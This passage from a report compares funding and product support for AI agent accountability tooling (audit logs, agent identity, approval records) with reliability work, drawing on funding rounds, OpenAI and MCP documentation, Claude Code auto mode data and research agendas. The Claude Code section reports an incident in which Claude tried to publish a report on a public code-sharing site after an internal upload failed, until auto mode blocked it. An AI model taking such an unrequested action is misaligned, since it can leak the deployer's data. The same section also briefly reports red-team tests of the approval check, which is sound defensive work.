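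Keycard's product is much closer to the delegation credentials described earlier. Arghire reports in *Keycard Emerges From Stealth Mode With $38 Million in Funding* that it uses cryptography to prove each agent's identity, owner and authorisation, and issues tokens limited to a task. But Keycard's chief executive, Ian Livingstone, presents the product as a way to get agents into use, since without trusted access controls "they can't leave the lab". The chief executive of Cyera, a much larger data security company, similarly says that big companies need to trust what agents can see and do before they can use them more widely (Whiting, 2026, *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026*).

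The investment firm DTCP had reached the same view a year earlier. Its *Deep Dive on Agents Infrastructure* (2025) predicts that corporate security chiefs will block large deployments that lack narrowly limited credentials and tamper-proof logs. If so, the market would supply accountability tooling without help, because companies would have to buy it to use agents. But how much they buy depends on what satisfies their security chiefs. DTCP also reports that most companies still regard workarounds, such as letting an agent use an employee's login, as "good enough for now". Under a shared login, the log could record the agent's email as the employee's.

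Asymptote Labs offers a free, open-source program, Beacon, that records the activity of more than 20 kinds of agent software in a common format. The company charges for software that uses those records to detect threats, enforce policies and block risky actions. AlleyWatch's *Asymptote Labs Raises $5.5M* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Justin D'Souza, as saying that the same data can help developers improve their agents. Giving the recorder away may help it spread, but it also suggests that the founders expect customers to pay more readily for prevention than for records.

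Pretxt's software compares an agent's actions with company rules and steers the agent back when it drifts. The company argues that blocking an agent outright slows work down, while flagging an error afterwards may come too late to prevent the damage, according to *With $5M in funding, Pretxt launches runtime oversight layer* (Wheatley, 2026). Zenity, which raised $125 million, monitors agents in real time and can block or alter their actions. *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million Norwest-led round* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Zenity concentrates on regulated industries such as finance and health care.

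Fragment is harder to classify. Its customers use its software as a shared record of transactions, which could help settle a dispute over an agent's payment. The software also checks that the accounts balance before money moves, and the company promises customers fewer accounting errors and less manual checking, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Fragment raises $12 million to help keep AI agents from going rogue*.

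The other common selling point of governance software is help with compliance. Gartner expects effective products to cut companies' regulatory expenses by 20%, partly by producing the documents regulators ask for.

None of these pitches offers answers to injured outsiders, which is unsurprising because outsiders don't buy the software. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, comes closest when he says that agents can put an organisation's clients and their data at risk, but he is promising to prevent the harm. Records made for a security team could still help the stranger who received the email if the deployer shared them or a court ordered it to.

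### Counting the funding rounds

*AI Governance Startup Funding 2025-2026*, by the market research company New Market Pitch, lists 25 funding rounds between July 2025 and early June 2026, worth $479.0 million in total. Companies that enforce policies on AI systems raised $215.0 million. Makers of "governance evidence tools" raised $46.2 million, or 9.6% of the total. No company on the list sells only audit software.

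The share that actually funds evidence about particular actions looks even smaller. Promptfoo, Vijil and AIM Intelligence, which mainly test AI systems for weaknesses, received $43.7 million of the $46.2 million. The remaining $2.5 million went to Ciphero, which captures and verifies a company's interactions with AI. Another $70 million of the overall total went to Delve, Zania and Complyance, which, according to the tracker's descriptions, use AI to do compliance work rather than hold agents to account.

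New Market Pitch argues that investors pay a premium for enforcement products, which can intervene in what an AI system does. The average funding round was $30.7 million for enforcement products and $9.2 million for evidence tools. But two companies, Noma Security and WitnessAI, raised $158 million of the enforcement money. The median round was $8.5 million for enforcement products and $7 million for evidence tools, so there is little sign of a premium outside those two deals.

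Totals also depend heavily on how governance is defined. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI governance market* counts $176.75 million from the start of 2025 to March 2026. The list of 25 totals $410.2 million for the last nine of those 15 months. A wider count, New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI governance market?* (2026), includes an $80 million round for Braintrust, an evaluation company that is not on the list of 25.

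The table below shows a sample of funding rounds, grouped by what the companies sell. It adds several deals from Ellison (2026), in *Enterprise AI Agent Funding Surges to $435M in Five Months*, one from SecurityWeek, and Geordie AI's $30 million round, which Fortune (2026) also reported. It leaves out general governance and compliance platforms that fit no single group. It also leaves out companies that mostly sell data or identity security for a whole business, because their rounds are so large that they would obscure the others. Software Strategies Blog (2026) lists $700 million for one of them, Saviynt, in December 2025 alone.

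| Company | Date | $ million | Main product | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Evaluation and reliability** | | **146.7** | | |
| Promptfoo | Jul 2025 | 18.4 | Security testing | New Market Pitch |
| AIM Intelligence | Aug 2025, Apr 2026 | 8.3 | Automated testing and guardrails | New Market Pitch |
| Vijil | Nov 2025 | 17.0 | Reliability and security testing | New Market Pitch |
| Braintrust | By May 2026 | 80.0 | Evaluation | New Market Pitch |
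| Arga Labs | By Sep 2026 | 10.0 | Replicas of business software for testing agents | Ellison |
| Pretxt | Nov 2026 | 5.0 | Correcting agents as they work | Wheatley |
| Disseqt AI | Nov 2026 | 8.0 | Testing and monitoring | Blake |
| **Observability** | | **49.5** | | |
| nexos.ai | Oct 2025 | 35.0 | Managing and observing AI use | New Market Pitch |
| Portal26 | Nov 2025 | 9.0 | Finding and analysing AI use | New Market Pitch |
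| Asymptote Labs | Oct 2026 | 5.5 | Recording agent activity, detecting threats | AlleyWatch |
| **Agent identity and security** | | **576.0** | | |
| Noma Security | Jul 2025 | 100.0 | AI and agent security | New Market Pitch |
| Cyata | Jul 2025 | 8.5 | Agent identities and permissions | New Market Pitch |
| Geordie AI | Sep 2025, May 2026 | 36.5 | Agent security and governance | New Market Pitch |
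| Keycard | Oct 2025 | 38.0 | Agent identities and permissions | Arghire |
| WitnessAI | Jan 2026 | 58.0 | AI security and governance | New Market Pitch |
| Capsule Security | Apr 2026 | 7.0 | Controlling agents' actions | New Market Pitch |
| Trent AI | Apr 2026 | 13.0 | Agent security | SecurityWeek |
| Zenity | Aug 2026 | 125.0 | Monitoring and blocking agents' actions | Gordon |
| Alice | By Sep 2026 | 140.0 | AI security | Ellison |
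| AIR | Sep 2026 | 50.0 | Vetting add-ons for agents | Ellison |
| **Records, approval and attribution** | | **28.1** | | |
| Fragment | Mid-2025 | 12.0 | Shared transaction records | Grigera Naón |
| Ciphero | Dec 2025 | 2.5 | Capturing and verifying AI interactions | New Market Pitch |
| OpenBox AI | Mar 2026 | 5.0 | Authorisation and audit trails | New Market Pitch |
| Iridius | Apr 2026 | 8.6 | Auditable AI for regulated work | New Market Pitch |

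One borderline company, Temporal, could change the result by itself. It sells software that lets a long task resume after a failure, which makes agents more reliable, but ordinary programs use it too. *AI Market Intelligence*, an online digest, lists a $300 million funding round for Temporal. In DTCP's 2025 figures, companies in Temporal's category had raised about $480 million, 98% of which went to Temporal, while agent authentication companies had raised $107 million.

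| How to count identity and security | Without Temporal | With Temporal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave both out | Reliability ahead, 5.2 to 1 | Reliability ahead, 15.9 to 1 |
| Count Cyata and Keycard as accountability tooling, leave security out | Reliability ahead, 2.0 to 1 | Reliability ahead, 6.0 to 1 |
| Count the whole group as accountability tooling | Accountability ahead, 4.1 to 1 | Accountability ahead, 1.4 to 1 |
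| Count Cyata and Keycard as accountability tooling, security as reliability work | Reliability ahead, 9.1 to 1 | Reliability ahead, 13.1 to 1 |

The two identity companies alone are probably the best match for the term "accountability tooling", since their credentials show who authorised an agent. Even if only those two are counted, reliability's lead depends heavily on Braintrust's funding round. Without that round and Temporal's, the two sides would be nearly equal, at $67 million and $75 million. Startup funding is therefore weak evidence that accountability tooling gets less money overall, but it does suggest that very little goes to companies whose main product is a record of what agents did.

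The case for a large imbalance depends more on the companies that build the models. US firms received $194 billion of venture capital for AI in 2025, about 75% of the world total, according to the OECD. If they spent 0.1% of that on reliability, the $194 million would exceed the total for the sample's reliability group. But they also build logs and permission systems, and the investment figures do not separate that work from reliability work.

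### How fast the money is arriving

New Market Pitch gives the clearest evidence of a recent surge because it applies one definition to both years. It counts $337.6 million in 13 deals from January to early May 2026, up from $57.0 million in four deals in the same months of 2025. The earlier period had only four deals, so one or two large rounds could account for much of the increase. Ellison counts another $435 million in 12 deals between April and September 2026, of which Alice and Zenity raised 61%.

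Blake reports that $409.7 million went to AI governance in 15 deals between 2 September and 10 November 2026. That would be about $180 million a month, compared with an average of $39.9 million in the list of 25 rounds. The article doesn't list the deals or give a source for the total, and no other publication seems to report it.

Four known deals from the period, including those of AIR and Asymptote Labs, total about $101 million. AI Score raised $5.4 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK startup AI Score raises $5.4M to scale its enterprise AI governance* (2026). AIUC, which offers standards, audits and insurance for agents, raised $40 million, according to a blog post, The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026). The other 11 deals would have to average $28 million, which is high for this market but possible.

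Cyera's $400 million extension in September also falls within the period. If the total included it, the other 14 deals would have raised only $9.7 million together, less than either AIUC or AIR raised alone. So the total probably excludes Cyera, and it may be a fair total for governance companies under some definition. But without a list of the deals, nobody can tell how much went to records and how much to blocking, testing or ordinary compliance software.

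Money is almost certainly going into agent oversight faster than it was in 2025, which suggests that investors have not ignored the whole area. But the use of agents is growing quickly too. Software Strategies Blog reports Gartner's forecast that spending on agents built into business software will reach $208.0 billion in 2026, up 136% from 2025, while spending on governance platforms will grow 77%. Spending on oversight doesn't have to grow as fast as spending on agents, since one log can cover many agents. Still, a company that more than doubles its number of agents without changing how it keeps records will have more actions to explain.

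### Large companies as buyers and competitors

Acquisitions are much larger than any of these rounds. Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) reports that Alphabet paid $32 billion for the security company Wiz, Palo Alto Networks spent $29 billion on three companies and ServiceNow spent $11.6 billion on three more. In an earlier count by the same blog, 13 startups that specialise in securing AI had raised only $414 million, less than ServiceNow paid for the identity security company Veza alone. The acquisition prices cannot be counted as spending on accountability, because they cover whole businesses with existing customers, and much of what those businesses sell has nothing to do with agents.

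The acquisitions matter more for their effect on startups. Analysys Mason's *Agentic AI and governance drove AI and data software providers' acquisitions* names AI governance as one of the main reasons for deals in the second half of 2025, with ServiceNow and Red Hat among the companies adding it to their products. Gartner expects major vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms by adding AI features to systems they already sell, while new startups crowd into application security and usage control. An investor who shares that view has a good reason to avoid a startup that sells only audit logs, even if customers want them. A deployer that gets its audit log free with a ServiceNow subscription would also appear in the spending figures as having bought no accountability tooling.

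## What AI companies ship and plan to ship

Product documentation shows what records customers get with the agent software they pay for. Suppose the company in the email case had built its agent with OpenAI's workspace agents, which employees can run from ChatGPT or Slack, on a schedule, or from another program. Workspace agents became generally available to business and education customers on 22 May 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

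An investigator would want to know whether the agent has an identity separate from its user's and whether the system stores each approval with the approver's name. They would also ask whether the company can export the log, whether someone else can verify it, and whether an outsider can find out who runs the agent.

### What a business customer gets

OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two ways for an agent to log in to a connected app. With an "end-user account", the agent uses the login of whoever is running it. If the app is email, the mail server would record the employee as the sender and might not show that an agent was involved. With an "agent-owned account", everyone who runs the agent shares one login, and the mail server would record that account but not the employee. The delegation token proposed by South and colleagues would identify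 both the employee and the agent to the mail server, which neither setting does.

Agents in Slack have to use shared logins, because Slack can't pause a run while each user signs in. OpenAI recommends using a service account, a login that belongs to no particular person. But administrators can also let builders publish agents that use the builder's own login, and OpenAI warns that other people may then be able to act as the builder. If a colleague used such an agent and it sent an email to the wrong person, the mail server would probably record the builder as the sender.

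OpenAI says each agent on Frontier, its platform for managing large numbers of agents, has its own identity and explicit permissions. *Management for Agents* reports that only selected customers, such as HP, Intuit and Uber, could use Frontier at launch.

Workspace agents ask for approval by default before any "write action", such as sending, editing or deleting something. The builder can change the setting to "Never ask" or write a custom rule for particular actions. The builder can also describe a limit in ordinary language, such as letting the agent email only one domain, and review the rule the software generates. South and colleagues suggested much the same method for limits on tasks.

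OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) lists the logged events, including the start and end of each run, the agent's messages, calls to connected apps, sign-ins to those apps, and changes to the agent's memory. The list does not include approvals or the approver's name. It may be incomplete, though, and customers can retrieve a trace of every run, which might show approvals. The system logs every change to an agent's configuration, so an investigator should at least be able to tell who switched approvals off.

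Customers can export these logs as files that OpenAI calls immutable, and 99% of events reach the log within 30 minutes. The logs come from the Compliance Platform, which is available only to Enterprise and Edu customers, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. A small firm on the cheaper Business plan can therefore run the same email agent without getting the exportable log. The platform keeps logs for 30 days, so if the stranger complained after five weeks, the company would have the log only if it had already downloaded a copy.

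For those 30 days, an auditor who suspected that a manager had edited the company's log could compare it with OpenAI's copy, if the company granted access. After OpenAI's copy expires, the auditor has only the file in the company's own storage. Neither the security overview nor the API documentation mentions signatures or hashes that would reveal an edit to that file.

Outsiders, such as the websites an agent visits, get the least information about it. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web for a user, signs its requests so that a website can confirm a visit came from it. The signature identifies the product but not the user, so the website would still have to ask OpenAI whose task it was.

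| Question | Answer for OpenAI's agents | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate identity? | Optional shared account in workspace agents | Released |
| | Own identity for every agent in Frontier | Launched to selected customers |
| Approval stored with a name? | Approval on by default, but absent from the published list of logged events | Approval released, record undocumented |
| Exportable log? | Yes, for Enterprise and Edu customers | Released |
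| Can someone else verify it? | Only against OpenAI's copy, for 30 days, with the customer's permission | Released |
| Can an outsider find out who runs it? | A website can identify ChatGPT Agent but not its user | Released |

### The other developers

These answers apply to OpenAI, and its competitors may do better or worse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison across companies. It documents 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. All 30 were general-purpose agents that the public could use without programming, and each had a large following or a major company behind it. Twelve were chat products, 13 were platforms for automating business tasks, and five mainly operated a browser, phone or computer.

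For each agent, the team filled in 45 fields from public documents without testing the agent, and a second annotator checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied and only four sent substantive comments. "None found" in the Index therefore means that the team found no public documentation of a feature, which may still exist.

The Index shows large gaps in what outsiders can learn. For 21 of the 30 agents, the team found no default practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with an AI. Seven agents had published network addresses and stable names that a website could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Users could see more, as ten agents showed a detailed trace of their actions and another six showed a summary of their reasoning. But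 12 agents either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit.

Developers also disclosed little about reliability. They had published nothing for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, and no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. They had published capability benchmark scores for nine. Because developers disclose little about either accountability or reliability, a missing document is a poor guide to how much they spend on each.

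Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent that can also do general computer work, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Those fields cover topics like guardrails and testing, so this doesn't show whether Claude Code keeps good approval records. Google's Gemini Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot Studio can both run agents that start when an email arrives or a database changes and work without human involvement. These runs have no approver to name, and the person accountable is presumably whoever set up the trigger.

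The Index covers Amazon partly as a company affected by another company's agent. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site, and then sued. If a company of Amazon's size has to go to court over this, the stranger in the email case has little chance of getting an agent's developer to change its practice.

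Open-source frameworks leave most record-keeping to whoever builds the agent. LangGraph can pause an agent until a person responds, but Zhang objects that the pause produces no verifiable history. OpenAI's software kit for building agents can make a tool wait for approval, using a setting Zhang describes as a simple on-off switch. Zhang concludes that researchers and companies "have built the policy layer but not the evidence layer". Zhang's own program competes with these tools, and a history can be useful without being verifiable. A developer could also add code to store each approver's name, but most teams probably ship something close to what the framework gives them.

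### What an interruption costs

An agent's main selling point is the time it saves, and every approval prompt reduces that saving. Suppose an agent saves an hour on a task but stops 40 times, and each prompt takes 30 seconds to read and answer. The user then saves 40 minutes instead of 60. The loss is larger if the user is away and the agent has to wait. A seller that charges by usage also earns nothing while the agent waits.

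Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) acknowledges that under this default "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that engineers at one customer hated the prompts, but that the security and legal teams would not let them skip permissions altogether.

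Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated check of each action. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking about everything. Anthropic previewed auto mode in March 2026, released it to all Claude Code users in July and made it the default for individual and team plans in August. In late October, it began extending the default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic has promised to email Enterprise administrators before auto mode becomes the default for them (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

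The commercial benefit appears large. Among team and enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes), though this may be partly because the most active programmers switched first. Anthropic also stopped charging users on most plans for the extra computation the check needs, so it evidently thinks fewer interruptions are worth paying for.

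OpenAI reasons similarly about Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI wants low-risk everyday actions to be "frictionless" and higher-risk ones to stop for review, and it keeps logs of what the agent did. Requiring approval for every action would give an investigator more entries to read, and neither company thinks its customers would tolerate it.

### What a click is worth as evidence

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so careful users would also approve most of them. But other figures from Anthropic suggest that many people have stopped reading the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter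 of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

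Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, although an outside vendor recruited the testers and recorded their answers. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an employee handling real customer data. Even if employees caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

These numbers give a rough idea of how much an approval tells an investigator. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, and that users approve 97% of the safe ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is then

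P(dangerous | approved) = (0.01 × 0.864) / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.0089

Approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%. After 50 prompts, when testers let 95% of dangerous commands through, approval lowers that probability only to 0.98%. A check that stopped 89% of dangerous commands and passed the same share of safe ones as the testers did would lower it to 0.11%.

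An approval record would still show that the employee had the authority and the opportunity to stop the email, but it would provide almost no evidence that the employee had considered the address. It could even mislead a manager who sees the employee's name beside the approval into blaming that employee for something most people would have clicked through. Recording how long the prompt was on screen and how many prompts the employee had already answered that day would help an investigator judge how much weight to give the click.

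People are more critical of an agent's larger requests. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than danger, but they suggest that users read the plans. A company could ask employees to approve a few plans instead of many actions and get more meaningful records. However, a plan to "email the customer about the late delivery" wouldn't show a mistyped address, so a rule would have to check the address.

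Kai, an engineer quoted in Anthropic's customer report, similarly uses auto mode for all coding work, often in three or four sessions at once, but goes back to reviewing each action when Claude's work affects other teams.

Automatic approval, or auto mode, probably makes an agent safer than a tired human does. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and auto mode blocked it. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked auto mode's check with synthetic examples, and Anthropic's fixes cut the share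 it missed from 12% to 7%.

By this report's definitions, all of this is reliability work. The announcement gives many measurements of how often the check stops a bad action, but it doesn't describe what the check records when it allows one. That record matters more when no employee has approved the action. If auto mode let a leak through, the deployer would want to know what information the check had received, which version of it was running, and whether the user or an administrator had turned on auto mode.

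### Release notes and roadmaps

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* contain 33 entries dated from 10 September to 26 October 2026. About ten give administrators more control over who can use or connect what. Most of the others announce new models, integrations and collaboration features. Only one adds a new audit log, which covers changes to Codex's policies and settings, not what the agent does. According to another entry, chats that users lock with a PIN stay in the compliance logs.

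One of the September features also makes attribution a little harder. A team can now connect an app once for everybody instead of having each member log in, but the whole team may then appear in the app as a single account, as with workspace agents in Slack.

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, matters more than any single product because it connects agents from many companies to their tools. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents supported it, and developers download its main software kits almost half a billion times a month. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the 28 July release, put scale first. Any copy of a tool's server can now answer any request without remembering earlier ones, and agents can store lists of tools for reuse. The announcement carries 17 endorsements from contributors and customers, and 14 of them, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's,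 mention scale or the new design that makes it possible. None of the 17 mentions audit trails, though Microsoft's also praises centralised "governance, identity, and observability".

The release did improve accountability in some ways. It tightened the rules for logging in and gave tools a simpler way to pause and ask the user a question. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to ask users to confirm deletions and the cost of new projects. The agent's software sends the answer back when it repeats the request, so the tool's server could log it. The release candidate from Model Context Protocol (2026) also standardised the labels that let an operator follow a call from the agent's software through the tool and on to other systems. Shared labels could help an investigator match the deployer's log to the vendor's, although their immediate use is finding faults.

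The release also begins to retire a feature called Logging, which will keep working for at least a year. This affects accountability less than the name suggests, because the feature let tools send diagnostic messages to the agent's software and did not keep a protected record of who did what.

Audit trails have made less progress on MCP's roadmaps. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed them first among the problems companies were running into, under a priority called enterprise readiness. That priority was the least defined of the four and had no working group. The maintainers, who decide what goes into the standard, said this was deliberate because they wanted affected companies to help define the work. They expected most of the work to become optional extensions, since the needs of large companies "shouldn't make the base protocol heavier for everyone else".

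By August, most of the enterprise work had turned into better authorisation, as the maintainers' review of the period for Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges. The new roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) has five priorities for the following six to twelve months:

| Priority | Main purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Messaging for long-running agents | Performance |
| A single way to transmit requests, with more caching | Performance |
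| Agent identity and security | Accountability and security |
| Clearer tool results and easier discovery of tools | Performance |
| Better software kits | Convenience for developers |

Agent identity, a topic "on the horizon" in March, had become a priority in its own right. The maintainers explain that MCP's login process assumes a person at a browser, but callers are increasingly agents that work for someone who isn't there or pass narrower permissions to other agents. Many servers still rely on pasted access keys and long-lived tokens. The maintainers plan to let an agent use its own identity or one that a user has delegated to it, and to make stolen tokens harder to use.

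The roadmap's listed deliverables don't include audit trails. They could still be added, because the maintainers describe the roadmap as their current thinking and leave each area open to further proposals, but proposals outside the priorities wait longer. Identity probably moved ahead because an agent can't get into a company's systems without it, while people can connect a tool without an audit trail.

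### Records for customers, and little for outsiders

The products largely fit the hypothesis that paying customers get records for their own use while outsiders get little. OpenAI offers exportable logs to its larger customers, whose administrators decide who else may read them. It presents its compliance tools as a way for customers in finance, health care, law and government to meet logging and audit requirements. Codex customers can also export activity logs for investigations, according to OpenAI's *Governance*. By contrast, most agents in the Index did not tell people by default that they were dealing with an AI, and platforms for business customers generally leave that disclosure to the customer.

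Two facts fit the hypothesis less well. OpenAI's signed requests help websites that don't pay it, so at least one developer has built something for outsiders. Paying customers also don't get everything an investigator would want, as the missing approval event and the 30-day limit show. They seem to get the records their security and compliance departments ask for, but not some that would be useful only in a dispute.

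Companies have reasonable grounds for some of this. The email agent's log contains employees' messages and customers' data, so a developer that showed it to anyone who complained would create a second leak. OpenAI lets only a workspace's owner grant access to conversation messages, and it logs every request for compliance data. A developer that doesn't know how a customer will use its agent would also struggle to write the notice that outsiders should see.

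These reasons don't justify hiding the agent itself. Perplexity defends Comet by arguing that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" and so need not obey a website's instructions to automated visitors. That argument supports giving the agent access, but a shop can still ask a human assistant who phones on someone's behalf who they work for. An agent could answer with its operator's name, or with a code that the developer could later match to a customer, without revealing anything else in the log. But websites can easily block an agent that identifies itself, which would make it less useful to its users than one that passes for Chrome.

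## What researchers study and funders pay for

University researchers and charitable funders have nothing to sell, so they could build the accountability tools that companies leave out. An early survey, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), suggests that hardly anyone was doing so. It drew on interviews with 35 people at 24 organisations who audited AI systems or built tools for auditors, and it catalogued 390 tools. The paper defines an audit as an independent evaluation of a deployed system's performance, fairness or safety, such as a test of whether hiring software discriminates.

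The numbers below come from the version of the paper that counts 390 tools, though another version counts 435. The text and summary table in the 390-tool version differ slightly.

| Stage of an audit | What the tools help auditors do | Count in text | Count in summary table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harms discovery | Choose which systems and harms to investigate | 43 | 45 |
| Standards | Set the principles and rules to audit against | 184 | 194 |
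| Transparency infrastructure | Examine data or models with the operator's help | 12 | 13 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence about a system's behaviour | 42 | 43 |
| Performance analysis | Measure and explain a system's behaviour | 116 | 126 |
| Audit communication | Present the results to a wider audience | 2 | 2 |
| Advocacy | Campaign for changes after an audit | 13 | 14 |
| Total | | 412 | 437 |

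Both totals exceed 390, probably because some tools appear under more than one stage. Standards and performance analysis make up 73% of the entries. Tools for communicating audits, for advocacy and for access to an operator's evidence together make up 7%.

This imbalance partly reflects what is easy to publish. The standards category includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% of its tools came with any code or data. Each tool counts once, whether it is a one-page checklist or a large piece of software. The search was also mostly in English, so it probably missed tools from other parts of the world.

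The interviews are better evidence of what auditors lacked. Lack of access to data was one of their most frequent complaints. Companies had built 75% of the tools that rely on the operator's help to get evidence. One auditor said that the people companies let in are usually those "willing to say nice things". Another wanted a compulsory standard interface for testing online platforms. Auditors also said that a lack of money in particular could keep an audit from having any effect.

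The catalogue ends in September 2023, before agents were widely used, and covers audits of whole systems. A hash-chained log of the misdirected email would not clearly fit any of the seven stages. The survey therefore describes where the field started, and research agendas have changed since.

### What the research agendas emphasise

The Singapore Consensus is a statement of priorities for technical research on AI safety, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the latest edition in July, after a meeting in Singapore in May. The previous edition's main areas were risk assessment, development and control. The new one adds a fourth, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. This area includes infrastructure for identifying agents and tracing their actions.

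Accountability tooling for AI agents is still a small part of the research agenda. The main report has 34 pages on research priorities. Of these, 14 are about building trustworthy, secure and reliable systems, ten are about risk assessment, much of which concerns evaluation, and two are about infrastructure and institutions for agents.

A companion report on managing the risks of agents, by contrast, sets out ten principles over 23 pages and gives traceable identity and auditability three pages each, as many as any other principle. Page counts are a crude measure, and the 14-page chapter also covers topics like removing dangerous knowledge from models. But the main report lists problems that need research, while the companion collects practices that developers and deployers can adopt. The contributors seem to regard accountability tooling mainly as something companies should already be using.

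The main report also lists six research priorities for agents in the economy. Five are about making agents behave well or stopping them when they don't:

- safe design and confinement to controlled environments
- benchmarks that match real-world reliability
- defences against hidden instructions that hijack an agent
- monitoring and intervention while an agent runs
- adversarial testing of several agents together

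The sixth is infrastructure to identify and authenticate agents so that others can trace their actions. Bengio and colleagues do not explicitly rank the list, and they acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to order the objectives. Their reason for the emphasis, which is commercial as well as safety-related, is that worries about reliability and security are among the main things holding back the use of agents.

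Within accountability, identity is further along than record-keeping. The companion report's examples of traceable identity include several working products, such as Google Cloud's credentials for individual agents and the signed requests of ChatGPT Agent. Its examples of auditability are mostly frameworks and recommendations. The clearest exception is an Alibaba Cloud service that logs when agents' credentials are created, changed and retrieved, but not what the agents do with them. In the plans for MCP, too, agent identity became a priority but audit trails did not.

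"Attribution" also covers two problems, and work on them is at different stages. Within agent infrastructure, Bengio and colleagues see the strongest agreement on attribution through identity credentials, which can show whose agent acted. They describe methods for attributing responsibility for an agent's failure as "still nascent".

Provenance has its own section, but it mostly covers the older sense of the term, marking AI-generated pictures and text. The contributors think the largest barrier there is standardising the methods and getting applications to use them, though they also want more reliable methods.

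Accountability is even less prominent in the *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*, a current call for proposals from Schmidt Sciences, a large philanthropy. The call has three aims: to characterise and forecast misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), to develop measurements and interventions that work across systems, and to oversee AI with superhuman capabilities while addressing the risks of many agents interacting. A project on tracing responsibility between agents might fit the third aim, but none of the three mentions accountability.

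### Grants and their terms

Funders have offered grants for work on agent identity since at least the end of 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals issued that December, covered systems for attributing agents' actions and verifying their identity, as well as evaluations of agents' safety. The fund's backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it has more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. fundsforNGOs, a grant listing, lists limits of $500,000 and one year per project for the agent call.

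The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs the largest programme with a published budget. Its *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) describes a £49.8 million effort to let agents deal with one another securely. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a smaller joint call with ARIA, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org.

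| Call | Published sums | Topic closest to accountability | Other topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Safety Fund, December 2024 | Up to $500,000 a project | Agent identity and attribution | Safety evaluations of agents |
| ARIA, February 2026 | £49.8 million for the programme | Reports on what agents did | Negotiation, security protocols, basic research |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $5 million a project | Possibly multi-agent risks | Misalignment, measurement, oversight |
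| Google DeepMind and partners, June 2026 | Up to $10 million in total | Protocols for identity, reputation and commitment | Test environments, the behaviour of agent networks, oversight |

These sums can't be used to calculate the ratio of reliability to accountability funding. Each call covers several kinds of work without saying how the money is divided among them, and two give only a limit per project. Funders may also pay for different work than they asked for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 recipients, but the awards came from several calls, including ones on biosecurity and cybersecurity, so at most part of that money went to agent identity.

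ARIA's programme best shows how much of an "infrastructure" budget goes to accountability. One of the four components it wants for agents turns the trace of an agent's run into a short, convincing report, which could include a check that the agent followed the agreed protocol. Such a report would be useful after the email leak. However, ARIA expected its February call to focus mostly on two other components, for negotiating and for designing secure protocols. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page still includes "verifiable reporting" among the tools it invites people to build, and applications are now open on a rolling basis.

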